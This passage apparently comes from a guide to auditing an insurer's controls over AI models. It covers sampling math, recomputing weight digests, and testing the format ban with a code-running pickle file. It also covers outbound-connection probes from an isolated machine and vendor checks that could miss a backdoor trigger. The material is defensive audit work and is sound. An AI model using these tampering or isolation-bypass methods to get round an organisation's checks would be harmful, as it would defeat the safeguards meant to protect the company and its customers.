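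Some of the missing models will have an innocent explanation. The intake machine downloads models that reviewers later reject, and the insurer may let data scientists try unreviewed models on an isolated test machine. The auditor can sort the downloads by machine to separate these cases from an unapproved model on a laptop that holds customers' letters.

Financial auditors face the same problem with missing records. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US regulator that oversees audits of public companies, warns that a sample of recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to sample from a source that includes them. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can start from shipping documents, because shipped goods should appear in them even if nobody recorded the sale. For models, an auditor can start from the download log in the same way.

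The log may also have gaps. To check, the auditor can compare the model caches on a few laptops and GPU servers with the log. A cached model that isn't in the log may have arrived before the log began or by a route that bypasses the proxy. If it bypassed the proxy, the count of 520 is too low.

### How many items to check

Once the auditor has a complete list, a random sample can show how often staff break a rule. If a share *p* of the items fails, each randomly chosen item passes with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* items in the sample pass, so that the auditor misses every failure, is:

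(1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 0.049. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Rarer failures need much larger samples:

| Share of items that fail | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes a very large population. In a list of 400 models, each model that passes makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to fail, so 55 items are enough to find a 5% failure rate. A standard from ASTM (2023) adjusts for this by using the hypergeometric distribution for samples with no failures drawn from a limited number of items. The difference is small enough that an auditor can simply use 59.

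The formula also shows why the completeness test has to come first. The share of unregistered models in the registry is zero, so the chance of missing them is (1 − 0)^*n*, which equals 1 for any sample size. Even an auditor who checked all 400 entries would find none of the 120 missing models. In the log, at least 120 of the 520 models (23%) are unregistered, so a random sample of 12 has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

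The PCAOB uses nearly the same numbers in an example. If an auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more failures, that risk may be too high. The example doesn't cover a single failure, but if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no more than one failure about 19% of the time, so finding one is a good reason to check more items.

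Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who cannot test a selected item should ordinarily treat it as a failure. If the insurer can't find the approval record for one of the 59 models, the auditor shouldn't replace that model with one that is easier to test.

A tolerable rate of 5% makes sense for paperwork, such as approvals without a review date, but less sense for tampering, because one malicious model can cause a serious incident. If exactly one of the 400 models is malicious, a sample of 59 has an 85% chance of missing it. The auditor should use software to check every model for tampering where possible, and sample only for checks that need a person.

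### Recomputing the digests

Before hashing anything, the auditor needs a trustworthy list of expected digests. If one employee can both replace a model and edit its digest in the registry, a match won't show that the model is the original. The signed manifest is a better reference if that employee can't sign a new one.

The auditor first checks the signature on the manifest and the signer's identity, then hashes the files in the storage that the production server reads. The auditor should preferably compute the hashes with their own tool on another machine, because an attacker who controls the server could make it report any hash. Every file's hash has to match the manifest, and the folder should contain no files that the manifest doesn't list.

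Matching files on disk don't prove the server is using them. A server that started in October may still have October's weights in memory, even if somebody has since replaced the files. The auditor should look for a log entry showing that the server checked the model when it loaded it, or ask the insurer to restart the server with the verified files.

The auditor should also test what happens when verification fails. On a test copy of the serving platform, the auditor changes one byte of a weight file and tries to start the server, then restores the file, deletes the signature and tries again. The server should refuse to start both times. Comparing digests alone would not show whether the platform logs a warning but loads the model anyway.

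### Trying what the rules forbid

To test the format rule, the auditor can make a pickle file that creates an empty text file called `loaded.txt` when a program loads it. The auditor submits the pickle to the registry's intake process, once with its real extension and once with `.safetensors`, and then tries to load it with each library the insurer uses. If `loaded.txt` appears, the pickle has run code.

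PyTorch's weights-only loading should reject this file, so a rejection wouldn't prove that the insurer's ban on pickle files works. A second pickle file containing only ordinary weights would pass weights-only loading, so it would test the ban itself. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a deployment policy can reject pickle regardless of what a model's signature certifies. The auditor should therefore give both files a valid test signature, so that neither is rejected because of its signature.

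The insurer can't realistically stop every notebook from opening a pickle file, because the pickle module comes with Python. On data scientists' machines, a fairer test is whether the insurer's regular search for banned files finds the auditor's file, and how long that takes.

For isolation, the auditor works inside the environment where the insurer first loads unfamiliar models, under the same account. From there, the auditor tries to:

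- contact a web server that the auditor controls, by name and by numerical address
- upload a small file to a test repository on Hugging Face
- open the database of customers' letters
- read a Kubernetes token or any password in the environment variables

All of these attempts should fail. If the insurer claims to monitor the machine, somebody should also notice the attempts. To test this, the auditor should warn one senior manager in advance but not the staff who watch the alerts.

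The auditor should also run each test on an ordinary machine for comparison. If the auditor's web server is down, the isolated machine will seem secure even if it has no firewall. Likewise, the auditor should confirm that the pickle file creates `loaded.txt` on an unprotected test machine before treating a missing `loaded.txt` elsewhere as evidence that the control works.

The registry's download block is just as easy to test. The auditor uses a normal laptop to request a small unapproved model through the proxy, then removes the proxy setting and requests the same model directly from Hugging Face.

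### The AI Controls Matrix

An auditor can find published criteria for these tests in the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a model security domain with 13 controls, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). A company can publish a self-assessment (STAR for AI Level 1) or obtain a certificate from an outside auditor (Level 2).

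The alliance publishes separate test steps for different roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that train and distribute models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build applications on models, such as the insurer. These are the controls closest to the four criteria:

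| Criterion | Closest control | What the test steps leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curated registry | UEM-02: a list of approved "sources of applications (stores)" | Comparing the approved sources with actual downloads |
| Weight verification | MDS-08: "calculate and compare checksums"; MDS-09: verify signatures whenever a model "changes hands or is loaded from storage" | Having the auditor recompute a digest |
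| Format rules | MDS-13: "Adopt secure model formats and processes for AI model serialization where applicable" | Trying to load a banned file |
| Isolation | I&S-03: restrict communications to "only authenticated and authorized connections" | Trying to connect out from the isolated machine |

The matrix has a control specifically about model formats, which the general criteria for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 lack. Bregkou lists this control among seven AI-specific protections missing from the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. The words "where applicable" are open to interpretation, so the insurer's own list of permitted formats is easier to test.

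The guidelines for model providers cover audit scope well. Under them, the auditor confirms that the audit includes training environments and that the company's endpoint rules cover research workstations and GPU servers. The development policy should also include requirements for securing notebooks. An insurer that followed these guidelines would find it hard to leave its data science servers out of the audit.

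They include a completeness test, "Population Verification", under the control for secure development (AIS-04). The auditor obtains a full inventory of models and compares it with training logs and deployment pipelines. However, the test covers models that the company "developed or modified", so it could miss a model that somebody downloaded and used unchanged. The steps for application providers under the same control have no completeness test, although these companies are especially likely to use other people's models. The insurer's auditor should use Population Verification and also compare the inventory with download logs.

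In most of the other steps, the auditor checks whether a process exists and is documented. Under MDS-08, the auditor of a model provider examines how the company makes and protects checksums and how often it compares them. A company with tidy records could pass all seven steps while a server ran a tampered model. The I&S-03 steps for model providers cover who can deploy or change a model and whether the company monitors its network, but they don't specifically mention blocking a model's outbound connections.

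The application provider steps for MDS-13 warn about pickle and PyTorch's `.pt` files, and they recommend sandboxes and a log of every time a model is loaded. The model provider steps are much vaguer, and their introduction describes a different role, companies that orchestrate AI services. In the application provider guidelines, the steps for checking model documentation (MDS-03) are the same as those for checking signatures (MDS-09), apparently because of another editing mistake, so an auditor who followed them literally would check the signatures twice.

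The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is often a better guide to what evidence to request. It recommends comparing checksums in both production and test environments, automatically verifying signatures whenever a model is loaded, and logging the results. It also recommends that scan records include the scanner's configuration, the model, the time and the result. The auditing guidelines encourage auditors to adapt the steps using their own judgement, so an auditor can use these records and add the practical tests without departing from the framework.

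### Access and cost

The auditor needs read access to the registry, the approval records and the model storage, and a test account with the same rights as an ordinary data scientist. The auditor doesn't need to copy the weights or see any customer's letter. Some of the tests look like attacks, so the insurer should approve them in writing, listing the dates and machines.

The auditor should get the download logs directly from the people who run the proxy, or watch them export the logs. If the data science team prepares the list instead, it could leave out a model by mistake or on purpose, and the completeness test would lose its value.

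If the 400 models average 20 GB each, they take up 8 TB. Hashing all of them takes a little over two hours at 1 GB per second, or about 17 hours on a slow disk that reads 130 MB per second. The job can run unattended, so the auditor has little reason to check only a sample.

Reading approval records takes longer. At half an hour each, 59 records take about 30 hours and all 400 take 200. According to the PCAOB, whether a sample is acceptable depends on how the cost of checking everything compares with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. The insurer might therefore have the auditor read the records of every production model that handles customers' letters and a sample of the rest. The practical tests of formats and isolation might take another day or two, mostly for preparation.

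A small company could run the cheapest tests itself before it pays for an audit. It could compare the registry with the download log and try to reach the internet from the isolated machine. Neither test needs special tools, and either can expose a control that is documented but not enforced.

### Vendors that keep their weights private

A vendor that denies customers access to its weights can still let an auditor check them. The auditor can visit the vendor, watch the digests being computed and compare them with a signed manifest. The weights stay on site, and a digest reveals nothing useful about them. If the digest differs from the one the auditor saw six months earlier, the vendor should be able to produce an approved change record.

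One audit visit could serve many customers. The Coalition for Secure AI allows other parties to add signed claims about a model to the producer's own, so an independent auditor could sign a statement that gives the model's digest, the date and the tests it passed. Customers would then have to trust the auditor rather than the vendor's description of its own controls.

The vendor has to agree to such a visit, so the insurer should negotiate it before signing the contract. The matrix's control on service agreements (STA-11) includes a right to audit and to have a third party assess the supplier. Without that right, the insurer can do little more than review contracts, certificates and audit reports, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes for companies that use a model without training it. A Level 2 certificate is better evidence than a Level 1 self-assessment, but the insurer still has to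 check whether the certificate covers the product being bought.

If the insurer uses the model only through an online service, even a visit can't confirm that the server answering its requests runs the files the auditor hashed. The insurer can partly make up for this by sending the same 500 invented letters every month and comparing the answers. If many letters move to different categories and the vendor has announced no update, the insurer can ask the vendor what changed. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence that the model is the same, because the 500 letters might not contain a new backdoor's trigger.
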